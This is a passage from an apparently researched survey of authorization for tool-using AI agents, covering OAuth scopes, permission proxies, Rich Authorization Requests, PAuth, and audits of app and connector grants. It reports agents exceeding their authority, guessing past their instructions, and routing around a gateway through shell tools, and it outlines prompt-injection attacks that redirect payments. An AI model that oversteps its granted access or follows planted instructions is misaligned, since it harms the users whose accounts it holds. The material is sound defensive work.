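The demand on users is a bigger problem. Zhu and colleagues had a language model generate three months of typical Gmail requests and simulated users with different habits. Depending on the user, 18–60% of requests required confirmation. A user who always chose "Always allow" had to confirm only the first few requests but had little protection after that. For a user simulated by a security-minded language model, MiniScope required a quarter as many confirmations as asking about each method separately. No real people took part, so the figures don't show whether users would read the prompts, though Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that many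 wouldn't.

### Filtering data on the user's own device

A proxy can also run on the user's phone or computer. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) describes one built for ordinary apps that need only part of what a scope covers. For instance, a travel feature in Uber needs flight dates from confirmation emails, but Gmail's scopes make the user share all mail.

With OAuthHub, the app's developer writes a manifest, a short list of processing steps that the user can inspect. Uber's manifest would list steps to fetch the mail, keep the messages that look like flight confirmations, extract the dates and send only the dates to Uber. The hub on the user's device holds the Gmail token and carries out the steps. Users can also limit how often an app gets data, which folders or file types it can use, and when its access ends.

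The hub can filter actions as well as data. The note-taking app Notability requests access to every folder in Google Drive to make backups. A manifest can check the destination of each write and block any outside one chosen folder. The contract task needs this same limit for its attachment.

Li and colleagues wrote manifests for the functions of 218 apps from the Google, Trello, Slack and GitHub marketplaces. OAuthHub could support all but six. For 161 apps, the manifest could filter out irrelevant items, and for 155 it could set conditions on what the app did. These numbers come from manifests, not from 218 working apps. To test the system, they adapted three sample apps, adding about 50 lines of code to each.

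They also ran two studies with people:

- Eighteen computer science students completed programming tasks in 9.1 minutes on average with OAuthHub and 18.0 minutes with the usual APIs. On a test set of the researchers' own data, the students' manifests filtered out 96% of emails.
- In an online survey of 100 people, 42.5% said they would probably refuse Zoom's normal request for calendar access. With OAuthHub's narrower request, 12.0% did. People may act differently when they actually want to use the app.

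The hub added an average of 0.2 seconds per request on a computer and 0.8 seconds on a phone. A phone that ran it constantly used 15–39% more energy than an idle one.

The main drawback is that apps cannot get data while the device is off. Most apps in the review need data when the user installs or uses them, so the device is already on. Apps that fetch data on a schedule have to wait until the device is back online. The six unsupported apps had to respond to other people's actions even when the user was away, for example by starting an automated test when a colleague changed the code.

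An agent that answers clients overnight has the same problem, and developers of agents can't always say in advance what data a job will need. OAuthHub therefore probably supports a smaller share of agents than the 97% it supports among ordinary apps. Running the hub on a home server or in the cloud would keep it available, but the user would have to maintain the server or trust the cloud provider.

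### When frameworks treat a tool as a permission

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of four software packages. LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex are libraries for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit lets agents use the payment company Stripe. All four let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the user has authorized the particular values in a call.

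LangChain, for example, looks up the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right format, and runs it. The format check doesn't catch an attacker's bank account number substituted for the merchant's, because both have the same format. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) independently reached the same conclusion about LangChain and LangGraph using a different method.

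This default is weak. A developer who gives an agent a `send_email` tool and adds no other limits has in effect allowed it to email anyone. Agents built with these libraries are not necessarily unsafe, though, because developers can add their own checks or require a person's approval, and Stripe's restricted keys limit what the toolkit can do. The audit also covers only particular versions of the public code, not Stripe's remote server.

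Mellafe Zuvic's own tool, ScopeGate, makes these checks before a call runs:

1. The rules must mention the tool.
2. Restricted arguments, such as an account number, must be on an approved list.
3. An amount of money must be a number within the allowed range.
4. Actions that could do harm if repeated must carry a key that identifies them.

ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a check or causes an error. An early version refused amounts greater than the limit, but it let through "NaN", a computer's value for "not a number", because NaN isn't greater than anything. Rules should therefore state which values to accept, not just which to refuse.

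The corrected version blocked all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reasons for earlier refusals and tried again. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. The tool's author designed these tests, so outside attackers might still find a way to bypass it.

### What can go wrong

The broad token still exists, and anyone who takes over the proxy can use it. Kodathala (2026) acknowledges in *aiAuthZ* that a fully compromised gateway defeats the design. A company proxy that holds tokens for a thousand mailboxes is also a more attractive target than one employee's agent. Without a proxy, though, the agent would hold the same token while reading text from strangers. The proxy runs fixed code and is easier to protect. It should still hold the narrowest token the service offers, so that a break-in does less damage.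 OAuthHub also encrypts each service's tokens with a separate key.

A rule that limits a tool can become outdated when the tool changes. For example, an update to Desktop Commander, which lets agents run commands on a computer, added an argument for choosing the program that interprets a command. A rule written for the old interpreter might approve a command that does something different in another. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) looked for such changes in 604 releases of 39 MCP servers. It found 580 changes to tools' inputs that kept every old call working, 412 of which also let the agent supply something new. Many of these additions were harmless, but at least 76 affected things like where data goes or what the tool acts on. A few servers accounted for most of the serious changes.

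Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight clients and scanners and found none that asks for approval again when a tool's inputs widen, though they couldn't determine this for two. Asking after every change to the inputs would have meant 1,197 requests over those releases. Their own rule requires approval unless the new version provably accepts nothing new, which would have meant 645 requests. Their proxy added about half a millisecond per call. The first line of the example mail rules is a simpler defence. It refuses any unlisted argument, so a new feature doesn't work until someone adds it to the list. Neither approach can detect a server that keeps the same inputs but changes what it does with them.

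People can also introduce mistakes when they edit rules. AWS gives the example of a shop that never allows bulk discounts on limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition so that the ban applies only to orders above 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order of 73 items can now get the discount. AWS's analysis tool compares the old and new rules and reports that the new ones are more permissive.

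Limiting the number of calls adds another difficulty, because widening one permission can block a call that was allowed before. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent that may delete files A and B once each. The proxy tries the permission for B first, then the one for A. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can then delete A again but not B.

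Some rules block legitimate work. On a banking benchmark, Kodathala's gateway stopped all seven calls that attackers had prompted, but it also stopped a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. AWS's gateway has a mode that lets calls through and records which ones the rules would have refused, which helps developers find such cases. Because the calls still go through, it is best to use this mode with test accounts.

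The proxy controls only the calls that reach it, so an agent with another route to the account can avoid the rules. When Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those for the sensitive action and never went through the gateway. Closing these other routes is therefore as important as the rules. The agent's computer shouldn't hold other credentials for the account or a browser in which the user is signed in. Kodathala also recommends turning off tools that duplicate the proxy's and blocking direct network connections.

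### When a proxy is worth its upkeep

A proxy is most useful for an agent that runs often, reads messages from strangers and has to be given a much broader scope than its job requires. One example is an agent that answers mail at a shared contracts address. Its tasks are similar enough that one set of rules can last for months, and the rules can prevent it from forwarding the mailbox to a stranger.

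For a single contract, writing and testing the rules would take longer than saving the client's email for the agent and sending the reply personally.

A proxy adds less where the service's own limits are good. A Slack bot that belongs to one channel needs few extra rules. On GitHub, a token limited to one repository and a protected main branch prevent the worst outcomes without another program to maintain. A proxy is worthwhile there if the agent must stay within one file, or if nobody can set up branch protection.

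A company can assign someone to maintain the rules and respond when they block real work. An individual will more often rely on a proxy run by another company, which means giving that company a token for the whole mailbox. This makes sense only if the user trusts the company more than the agent. With a small proxy on their own computer, the user doesn't have to give the token to another company. Such a proxy is easiest to keep secure if it offers only the few tools the job needs and can't forward any other call.

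## Authorising one call instead of a kind of call

Gmail could itself enforce the limits that a proxy adds if its permissions could be restricted to a particular recipient or conversation. The user would then approve one reply to one client instead of all outgoing email. Some services already offer permissions this narrow. A cloud storage token can cover a few named files, and a payment consent can fix the amount and the payee. Sharma and colleagues argue that even such narrow permissions could never describe everything people ask agents to do.

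### Cloud tokens for named files

Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview* describes how a program can narrow a token before passing it on:

1. The program gets a short-lived OAuth token for a service account, which may have access to every bucket (a top-level container for files) the company owns.
2. It writes a boundary of up to ten rules. Each rule names a bucket and the most that the token may do there, and can add a condition on the files' names.
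3. It exchanges the token for a new one that has no access outside those rules.

If the project folder in the contract task were in Cloud Storage, one rule would be enough:

```
{
  "availablePermissions": ["inRole:roles/storage.objectCreator"],
  "availableResource":
    "//storage.googleapis.com/projects/_/buckets/client-work",
  "availabilityCondition": {
    "expression": "resource.name.startsWith(
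      'projects/_/buckets/client-work/objects/contract/incoming/')"
  }
}
```

With this token, the agent could add files under `contract/incoming/` but couldn't read earlier drafts of the contract. Microsoft's `write` role on a folder would let the agent read and overwrite those drafts. The rule doesn't check what the agent puts in the files. The program also has to keep the original token away from the agent.

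The conditions compare text, so a small difference in wording can change which files they allow. One of Google Cloud's examples allows files whose names start with `customer-a`, which would also allow the files of a customer called `customer-abc`. Ending the prefix with a slash avoids this. Listing files needs a separate condition, because a listing is a request to the bucket, not to a file in it. A developer who overlooks this will see listings fail and may be tempted to grant access to the whole bucket.

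### Requests that name the amount and the payee

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) bring similar precision to OAuth consent. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a parameter called `authorization_details`, in which an app describes the access it wants as structured data. This is a shortened version of their main example, a bank transfer:

```
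[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "123.50" },
  "creditorName": "Merchant A",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" }
}]
```

The bank shows these details on the consent screen. If the customer agrees, the authorization server passes them to the payment API, either inside the token or when the API looks up the token. The API can then refuse any other amount or payee. An authorization server may ignore an unknown scope, but it must reject a structured request with an unknown type or field. A misspelt limit therefore causes an error rather than a broader token.

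The user can fill in part of the request. For example, an app can ask to read account information without saying which accounts, and the user picks them during consent. The Google Picker similarly lets the user choose files.

Values inside one object apply in every combination. An app that asks to `read` and `write` both `contacts` and `photos` gets all four combinations. To read contacts and write photos without the other two permissions, it has to send two objects in the same request.

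A mail service could define a type for the last step of the contract task:

```
{
  "type": "mail_reply",
  "in_reply_to": "1842",
  "to": ["client@example.com"],
  "max_messages": 1
}
```

If the agent waits until it has written the reply, the request could also include the full text, and the user would approve only that message. The service would have to count the messages itself, because the standard's common fields don't include one for the number of uses.

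RAR makes it harder to find the smallest sufficient grant. A program can compare two sets of scopes by listing the methods each allows, but Lodderstedt and colleagues provide no general way to tell whether one structured request covers less access than another, because each API defines what its fields mean.

### Checking whether a service supports RAR

The standard doesn't define types for mail, files or code. A service that wants to use it has to define its own types, design a consent screen for them and make its API enforce them. Buying an OAuth server that accepts `authorization_details` covers only part of this work.

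A developer can check for support in the metadata that an authorization server publishes about itself. A bank's entry might be:

```
"authorization_details_types_supported":
    ["payment_initiation", "account_information"]
```

If the list has no type for the job, the agent has to use scopes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists RAR as a published standard as of August 2026, but says that no standard defines a shared vocabulary for it or a way to translate a user's instructions into RAR requests. Two mail services that support RAR could therefore need different authorisation requests to send the same reply.

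*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, a draft from February 2026, would make the types easier to use by having services publish machine-readable descriptions of them. If a token's details were inadequate, the API could return an error with a corrected object for the app to use in its next request. This would help agents, which can't know every service's format in advance. But if planted instructions had led an agent to change the payee, the corrected object might name the attacker's account, and the user would have to notice the wrong name on the consent screen.

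### The argument that finer scopes can't work

Sharma and colleagues argue that dividing scopes more finely can't solve the problem, for three reasons:

- **Arguments multiply.** A bank that wanted a scope for every combination of 3 accounts, 200 payees and 10 ranges of amounts would need 6,000 scopes for transfers alone.
- **Amounts are continuous.** A scope such as `transfer_up_to_500` has to divide them into ranges, and would let an agent that should pay $100 pay $499.
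- **Some values don't exist yet.** In "pay a quarter of my Citi balance using my Chase account", the amount depends on what Citi reports.

The points about combinations and ranges are convincing for named scopes but not for RAR. A bank that uses RAR needs one type with fields for the account, payee and amount, not 6,000 types. Sharma and colleagues accept that RAR can carry exact values, but they object that the app must know every value when it asks, so a task with several calls becomes a series of approvals. South expects users to start giving these approvals without thinking.

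The main difficulty is therefore authorising a call that depends on values that don't exist yet. RAR can handle this in principle, because a bank can define its own fields, including one that means "a quarter of the balance at Citi". But Chase would still need a reliable way to learn that balance, since a compromised agent could report a false one.

### How PAuth checks a call

Sharma and colleagues' system, Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization (PAuth), gives Chase that evidence. The user approves the task as a whole, and each service works out which calls the task implies. For the Citi payment, it works like this:

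1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't change it, and the signed text goes to Citi and Chase.
2. A language model at each service translates the text into a short program. The program may use only a small part of the Python language, with no explicit loops. If the model fails to produce a valid program after two retries, the service authorizes nothing for this task.
3. Ordinary software at Chase keeps only the parts of the program that affect Chase's own call. The result, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice, describes the call Chase expects:

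   `Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)/4)`

4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in an envelope, a signed record of the value and the call that produced it.
5. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100, and attaches Citi's envelope.
6. Chase checks the signature, divides 400 by 4 and compares the result with the amount in the call.

If everything matches, Chase makes the payment without asking the user anything. These are the outcomes for some other calls:

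| Call to Chase | Outcome |
|---|---|
| $100 to Citi, with Citi's envelope | Chase pays |
| $101 to Citi | Chase asks the user |
| $100 to anyone else | Chase asks the user |
| $100 to Citi, with a balance envelope whose signature is invalid | Chase drops the call |

Chase can also check conditions. If the user had said to pay only when the balance is over $1,000, the $100 payment would no longer match.

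In a more complicated example, the user asks an agent to buy the cheapest item under $80 from an online shop and pay by bank transfer. The task doesn't state an exact price. The bank accepts the payment only if the shop's signed replies show that the item cost less than $80, that the agent added it to the cart, and that the cart's total equals the payment.

The checks may not stop the same call from being made twice. Sharma and colleagues say that PAuth leaves no permission behind after the task, but they describe no step that marks a call as used, so a second payment of $100 to Citi with the same envelope might match the same slice. They leave it to the services to prevent calls from being replayed from another session.

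PAuth can't predict values that a language model has to find or write. Suppose the task is to email the balance to the third address in a contacts file. The mail service puts a placeholder where the address should be, nothing matches the placeholder, and the user has to approve the call. The agent can avoid this by looking up the address first and rewriting the task with the address highlighted. The user then confirms and signs the new text.

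### What the evaluation tested

Sharma and colleagues built the AuthBench benchmark from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for testing agents' security. They added a shopping suite to AgentDojo's four existing suites.

| Suite | Tasks | Altered calls |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 52 |
| Slack | 19 | 73 |
| Workspace (mail, calendar and files) | 40 | 205 |
| Travel | 20 | 200 |
| Shopping | 5 | 104 |
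| Total | 100 | 634 |

For each task, the evaluation first replayed the correct calls and then sent altered ones. Some altered calls changed a sensitive value, such as the amount or recipient. Others used a tool the task didn't need or tried to skip a condition. This tests the services' checks without depending on whether a particular prompt injection fools a particular agent.

PAuth accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls, whether the tools ran inside one program or each suite ran on its own MCP server. "Blocked" means the service asks the user for approval, so the user could still allow a harmful call. The request would at least show the exact amount and recipient.

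Sharma and colleagues had clarified the wording of the 100 tasks that PAuth accepted. With AgentDojo's original wording, PAuth accepted 71 and asked the user about the other 29. In one original task, the agent must add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" in Slack. The clarified version specifies her name, email address and two channels.

The result for altered calls is less surprising than it looks, because once a service has the right slice, it only has to compare values, which ordinary software does reliably. The difficult step is translating the task, and the evidence that this works comes from the 100 tasks. Even if they were a random sample of clearly worded tasks, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of about 3%. GPT-4.1 did the translation in the main runs. Three other models also made no mistakes, but Sharma and colleagues tested them on only part of the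 benchmark.

Two of the researchers read the slices for all 100 tasks and judged them faithful, but one published example is looser than the user's request. The user asks the agent to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend". The bank's slice picks the first incoming payment of exactly 10.00 among the ten most recent transactions, whoever sent it, so a stranger who had also sent 10.00 could get the refund. The slice is also stricter than the request in one way, because it specifies the payment reference "Refund", which the user never mentioned. An agent that wrote a different reference might trigger a question.

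*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduces another 2026 benchmark, also called AuthBench, which uses 120 command-line tasks to test whether a model can work out which files a task needs to read, write or run. Frontier models sometimes withheld access the task needed and granted access it didn't need, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. Those models had to infer permissions from a task and its surroundings, whereas PAuth's models translate a task that already includes each value or instructions for finding it. This difference suggests that PAuth's perfect score depends heavily on clear wording.

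### Unclear instructions and unreliable translations

Sharma and colleagues assume that the user's task is unambiguous. They reply to critics that ambiguity is a separate problem, because OAuth gives too much access even when the task is as clear as "transfer exactly $100 to Bob". This is a valid criticism of OAuth, but PAuth depends on clear wording much more than OAuth does. They suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary.

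Agents don't always do this unprompted. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on coding instructions that deliberately left something out. The agents usually guessed and carried on, and 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. Because the gaps were deliberate, these rates don't show how often agents cross boundaries in ordinary use. PAuth would turn some of these guesses into questions, but an agent could also write its guess into the restated task, where a hurried user might miss it.

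The services' language models can make mistakes too. Sharma and colleagues expect these mistakes to cause extra questions rather than security breaches, because a service blocks every call that doesn't match. A mistranslation would have to produce the attacker's exact account number or amount to let a harmful call through. This argument is persuasive for random errors, but weaker when the agent and the service misread the task in the same way, which seems more likely if both use the same model. The agent would then make the wrong call, and the service would allow it because it matched.

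*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* criticizes PAuth on similar grounds, warning that a slice can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt could be used to request a broader one. It also argues that the design is circular, because the model that needs authorization writes the policy that controls it. In PAuth's basic design, however, each service's own model writes the policy from text the user signed, without access to the web or other outside data, so the charge of circularity doesn't apply. It does apply when the agent rewrites the task to fill in missing values. An agent that has read a malicious file could insert an attacker's address, and only the user's review would stop it.

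### Honest services, privacy and adoption

PAuth trusts each service to report its own data accurately, so Citi could inflate the balance and Chase would pay too much. Sharma and colleagues consider this a business dispute that could arise without an agent, which is reasonable for a bank. An email can be untrustworthy even when the mail service is honest, because Gmail's signed envelope can accurately record what the email contained but doesn't show whether its author deserves trust.

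Each service also has to see the task. In the contract task, GitHub would learn about the client's email and the planned reply, although it only needs to know about one line of code. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, since a service can't check a call against a task it hasn't seen. Some users and employers won't accept sharing this information.

Translation costs only $0.002 to $0.038 per task, though each service has to pay it separately. Getting services to adopt PAuth is harder. They can adopt it one at a time, but Chase can verify the quarter of the balance only if Citi signs its replies. For services that don't adopt it, an organisation can run a trusted proxy that performs PAuth's checks and holds the ordinary OAuth tokens. The user then depends on the proxy's security.

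Even with clear wording and wide adoption of exact authorization, an approved call could return something with more authority than the task needs, as Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*. An agent with permission to spend $20 on a read-only cloud computer might receive one with an administrator's credential attached, even though the price, order and delivery were all correct. They propose quarantining whatever a call returns until a separate check establishes what it can do. Few everyday mail or file tasks create new credentials, but tasks that set up servers or accounts often do.

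### Whether simpler limits are enough

Many tasks don't need PAuth. Someone who uses an agent to pay the same electricity company every month can fix the payee and set a maximum amount. Sharma and colleagues rightly object that a $500 maximum doesn't mean the agent may pay $499 when the user said $100, but with the payee fixed, the overpayment would probably become a credit on the user's own electricity account. Limits on the recipient prevent most of the serious harm in payments and mail, and services can easily enforce them.

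*AgentCap* (2026) also uses AgentDojo and gives an example of such limits written in advance, with one fixed policy for each kind of work. The policies mark which data an agent shouldn't trust and which arguments are sensitive. They can require the agent to look something up before it changes anything, and can prevent it from holding two dangerous permissions at once. They contain no rules for recognising particular attacks. However, the people who wrote the policies had already read the benchmark's task descriptions, so the policies may not fit new requests as well.

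Fixed limits work badly when the recipient depends on the result of an earlier call, as in the refund. No list prepared in advance contains the right account, and allowing refunds to anyone would let an attacker choose where the money goes. For a single refund, someone could look up the sender and then approve a structured request for that account and amount. A support agent that makes two hundred refunds a day needs something that can check each one against the bank's records, as PAuth does.

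These limits can help even when no attacker is involved. *DelegationBench* (2026) describes another benchmark, AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5–26.6% of runs, more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection. A service that enforces a fixed recipient or file will refuse a call that names a different one, whether or not an attacker caused it.

AuthBench can't show whether simple limits cover most of the ordinary tasks people actually give agents, because its tasks are simulated. Simple limits suit the contract task because the user knows the message, folder, repository and recipient at the start. The table compares what each approach could check if the mail, file and code services all supported it.

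| Step | RAR, with a request before each step | PAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Read the email | This message and its attachment | This message and its attachment |
| Save the attachment | The folder and file name | The folder, the file name, and that the file matches what the mail service returned |
| Change the line | The file and the exact new text | The file and the exact new text, if the user's task states it |
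| Reply | The recipient and the exact text | The recipient. The user has to approve the text |

PAuth's only extra check is on the attachment. It would also require only two approvals from the user, one for the task and one for the reply, while RAR would require four. A user with forty such contracts a day would face 80 approvals instead of 160, which is still too many for anyone to read with care. A standing limit that lets the agent write only to known clients would protect that user better, even though the agent would still choose the wording of each reply.

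## Auditing the access already granted

The agent may keep some of its access after it has replied to the client. The user's Google account lists the agent as a connected app until someone removes it, and a GitHub App stays installed after its last token expires. An audit finds these grants and those of every other app on the account, so that someone can decide which to keep, narrow or revoke.

Forgotten grants are common. Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) covers 22,332 apps connected to 21 organisations' Google Workspace accounts. Nearly half had gone unused for 90 days, and more than a thousand still had live tokens for users who no longer existed. Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report*, which covers 20 organisations, counts 4,335 grants with full access to Gmail and 8,968 with full access to Drive. The company sells security software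 and probably drew on its own customers, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

### A procedure for the review

1. List every connected app, personal access token, installed app and service account. Someone who looks only at OAuth apps will miss the tokens that users created by hand.
2. For each one, record its permissions, the objects they cover, who approved it, whether it acts as a user or as itself, when it expires and when anyone last used it.
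3. Compare the permissions with the smallest grant that would cover the app's stated function.
4. Compare the permissions with the calls the app has made, using the service's logs.
5. Revoke the grants that nobody needs, and replace the ones that are too broad.
6. Give each remaining grant an owner, a written reason and a date for the next review.

It makes sense to start with application permissions that cover a whole organisation, and with apps that can both read private data and send it out.

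Steps 3 and 4 find different problems. Suppose an app holds `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send`, and its stated function is to read receipts and email a summary. Both scopes fit that description. If the logs show that it hasn't sent anything for six months, the user has probably turned the summaries off, and the app can lose `gmail.send`. But a month of logs won't include a job that runs once a year, and an app that searches the whole mailbox every morning will seem to need all its access, even if its function requires only the messages from one shop.

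GitHub users can narrow access by editing a fine-grained token's permissions or changing which repositories an installed app can reach. With an OAuth app, the user usually has to revoke the grant and reconnect with fewer scopes. On Google, an app that uses `include_granted_scopes` could get the old scopes back if the user reconnects it before revoking them. If the app won't work with fewer scopes, the user can put a proxy in front of the account, give the app a separate account, or stop using it.

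Reviewing the contract agent's access takes a few minutes. The user removes its Google connection, which ends its access to both mail and files. Unless another job is coming, the user also removes the repository from the GitHub App's installation.

### Where the services show grants

| Service | Where to look | What the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, one user | Settings, under "Applications" for apps and "Developer settings" for tokens | Which program uses a personal access token |
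| GitHub, an organisation | The organisation's settings, which list installed apps and fine-grained tokens | Members' classic tokens |
| Google, one user | The account page for connected apps | Whether the app needs its scopes |
| Google, an organisation | The Admin console, under "API controls" | Whether the app needs its scopes |
| Microsoft 365 | "Enterprise applications" in Entra ID | What the app is for |

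In Google's Admin console, administrators can find Manage App Access under Security > Access and data control > API controls, according to GAT Labs. GitHub's list for organisations has a serious gap because it omits classic tokens, the broadest kind, though an organisation can block them altogether.

Longo and colleagues found that, in Microsoft 365, Entra ID shows an app's permissions but doesn't describe the app, so an administrator has to look up what it does elsewhere. An app can also appear under different names, such as "Zoom for M365" and "Zoom for Teams", each with its own permissions. Permissions can't always be checked before installation. When the researchers compared three ways to install a Wikipedia app, only the Teams store gave any information about permissions.

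These lists show what an app may do, but an administrator needs logs to see what it has done. The OAuth log in Google's Admin console records users' approvals and apps' calls. Microsoft can log each request to Graph and the app that made it, but only after an administrator turns this logging on, so someone who starts an audit today may have no record of last month's requests. GitHub's settings show roughly when someone last used a token, but not which operations they used it for.

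### The OhAuth audit of marketplace apps

In June 2026, OhAuth, a research project at the security company Offroad, published the results of step 3 for the whole of Google's and GitHub's marketplaces. It flagged 677 of the 2,890 apps (1,595 from Google's and 1,295 from GitHub's) for at least one permission beyond their stated function.

Help Net Security reports that most of the flagged apps asked for the right category of access but too much of it. Philip Shteyn, Offroad's chief technology officer, put the share at about 90% on Google and 60% on GitHub. The rest requested permissions that seemed unrelated to their purpose. One, an automatic email responder, also held scopes for Drive, Docs and Calendar.

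One app that saves files from web addresses to Drive, with more than 3.8 million installs, can see, edit and delete every file in the user's Drive, although the narrower `drive.file` scope would be enough. Some of the other apps had no narrower scope to request. For example, Google has no scope that lets an app edit calendar events but not delete them.

The 677 apps had at least 1.82 billion installs in total. Offroad added up the install labels in the marketplaces, which are rounded figures such as "1M+", so the true number of installs could be higher. The number of people is certainly lower, because someone with five of the apps is counted five times. The total also doesn't show how many of those installs still have working tokens.

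Offroad sells identity security, so it benefits from alarming results, and Help Net Security doesn't explain how it decided that a permission went beyond an app's function. Two of the audit's figures suggest that the test was strict. The audit found 281 Google apps with broad access to Drive and 266 whose high-level Drive access went beyond their purpose. If "broad" and "high-level" mean the same thing, Offroad accepted the need for such access in only 15 cases, although backup, synchronisation and search apps all have good reasons to ask for it. The examples are convincing, but the total of 677 is best read as a count of apps worth checking.

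Offroad also found 206 apps whose publishers' web domains no longer worked, and 89 whose publishers' domains were for sale. Someone who bought such a domain could receive the publisher's mail, use it to recover the publisher's account and take over the app, along with the access that users had already granted. Comparing an app's scopes with its functions wouldn't reveal this danger, so a reviewer should also check that the publisher still exists.

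According to Shteyn, the marketplaces check apps mainly when approving them. Offroad reported its findings to Google and GitHub two weeks before publication. Neither company treated the findings as a vulnerability that needed immediate action, and none of the reported apps had changed by publication.

### Unusual permissions in Microsoft 365 apps

Microsoft's stores would be harder to audit in the same way. Longo and colleagues found 8,232 apps in Microsoft's marketplace but could assemble only 1,069 with both a usable description and a list of permissions. They combined four sources:

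| Source | Apps |
|---|---|
| Automated installation in a test organisation | 432 |
| Apps that people had installed at the researchers' university | 285 |
| Teams store | 348 |
| SharePoint store | 221 |
| Total | 1,286 |

They then removed duplicates, uncertain matches, and apps with very short or non-English descriptions. Many automated installations failed with an error or needed an extra registration step, and some apps asked for no permissions at all, so the low number doesn't mean that every other developer hid an app's permissions. An administrator who wants to compare apps before installing them would still run into the same obstacles.

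Longo and colleagues had no list of correct permissions, so they compared each app with similar ones. A program sorted the apps by their descriptions into 24 groups, such as file management and workspace booking. They then used three standard outlier-detection methods to find unusual sets of permissions within each group. All three methods flagged the same 139 apps, or 13%.

To show which permissions made an app stand out, the researchers scored each one. If *p* is the share of apps in a group of *N* that request a permission, the score works out as:

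```
log(1/p) / log(N)          if the app requests the permission
log(1/(1 − p)) / log(N)    if it does not
```

In a group of 64 apps, an app scores 1 for a permission that only it requests, 0.5 for one that eight of the apps request, and 0.17 for one that half of them request. The second line covers apps that lack a permission most of their group has.

The score measures rarity, which isn't the same as excess. Longo and colleagues inspected eight of the flagged apps by hand and concluded that six had permissions that seemed excessive or hard to justify. Their notes on the individual apps clearly support only four:

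| App | Function | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation Tracker | Manages time off | Can change every employee's calendar, and can change mailbox settings |
| Seismic for Outlook | Sales material and meetings | Can read the organisation's whole directory |
| monday.com | Project management | Can change how every user signs in |
| Officely | Desk booking | Can delete any chat message in the organisation |
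| Podio | Builds custom workflows | Broad access, but plausible for its function |
| TeamOrgChart | Draws organisation charts | Too few permissions for its function |
| Brochesia | Remote help for on-site workers | Only permissions limited to particular teams |
| Vizerto | Answers questions about a business | Only permissions limited to particular chats and teams |

The method flagged Brochesia and Vizerto because they used the narrow, resource-specific permissions that few other apps request. An administrator who removed every flagged app would therefore remove apps made by some of the most careful developers.

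Even the four clear cases are worth asking the developer about. Longo and colleagues didn't expect a vacation tracker to change mailbox settings, but in Microsoft 365 those settings include automatic replies, so the app may use the permission to set an out-of-office message. The permission could be the narrowest one available for that feature.

Common permissions can also be excessive, and comparing an app with its competitors can't reveal excesses they all share. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether the permissions of the most and least unusual apps matched their descriptions. It mostly rated the least unusual apps as safe, but considered HubSpot and Applauz risky. Both were described as notification tools but asked to read Teams conversations. The outlier methods hadn't flagged them because many other notification apps asked for the same access.

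Longo and colleagues looked only at the permissions apps request, not at how the apps use them. Their scores can help an administrator with hundreds of apps decide which to review first, but each review still requires steps 3 and 4.

### What the ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested

Agents' connectors are easier to check because each offers a fixed list of tools. Zhu and colleagues recorded the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested when a user connected a service. They then used MiniScope's solver to find the smallest set of scopes that covered the connector's tools. The table shows how many API methods the requested set and the smallest set allowed.

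| Service | ChatGPT, requested | ChatGPT, needed | Claude, requested | Claude, needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google Drive | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

(The paper's table labels the third row "Google Storage", but its text discusses Google Drive.)

Six of the nine connectors requested more access than their tools required. ChatGPT presented its Gmail and Calendar connectors as read-only, but their permissions also allowed them to change and delete messages and events. Claude's Drive connector was also presented as read-only, but an optional scope allowed it to change and delete files. ChatGPT's Dropbox connector had access to sharing details and collaborators, which its tools didn't use.

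The "needed" columns count the methods a connector could reach with the narrowest scopes that still supported its tools, not the methods those tools called. Gmail's 32 methods include many that neither connector used, so better scope choices could have removed only 18 methods from ChatGPT's Gmail connector.

The paper dates from December 2025, and either company may have changed its connectors since. The consent screen is a better guide for someone connecting one now. People who connected theirs in 2025 should check which scopes it still has, because requesting fewer scopes from new users doesn't automatically remove those already granted. They may need to disconnect and reconnect the service.

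### What the Salesloft Drift tokens allowed

In August 2025 an attacker used Salesloft's OAuth tokens to take data from hundreds of other companies. Many businesses that used Salesloft's website chatbot, Drift, had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records.

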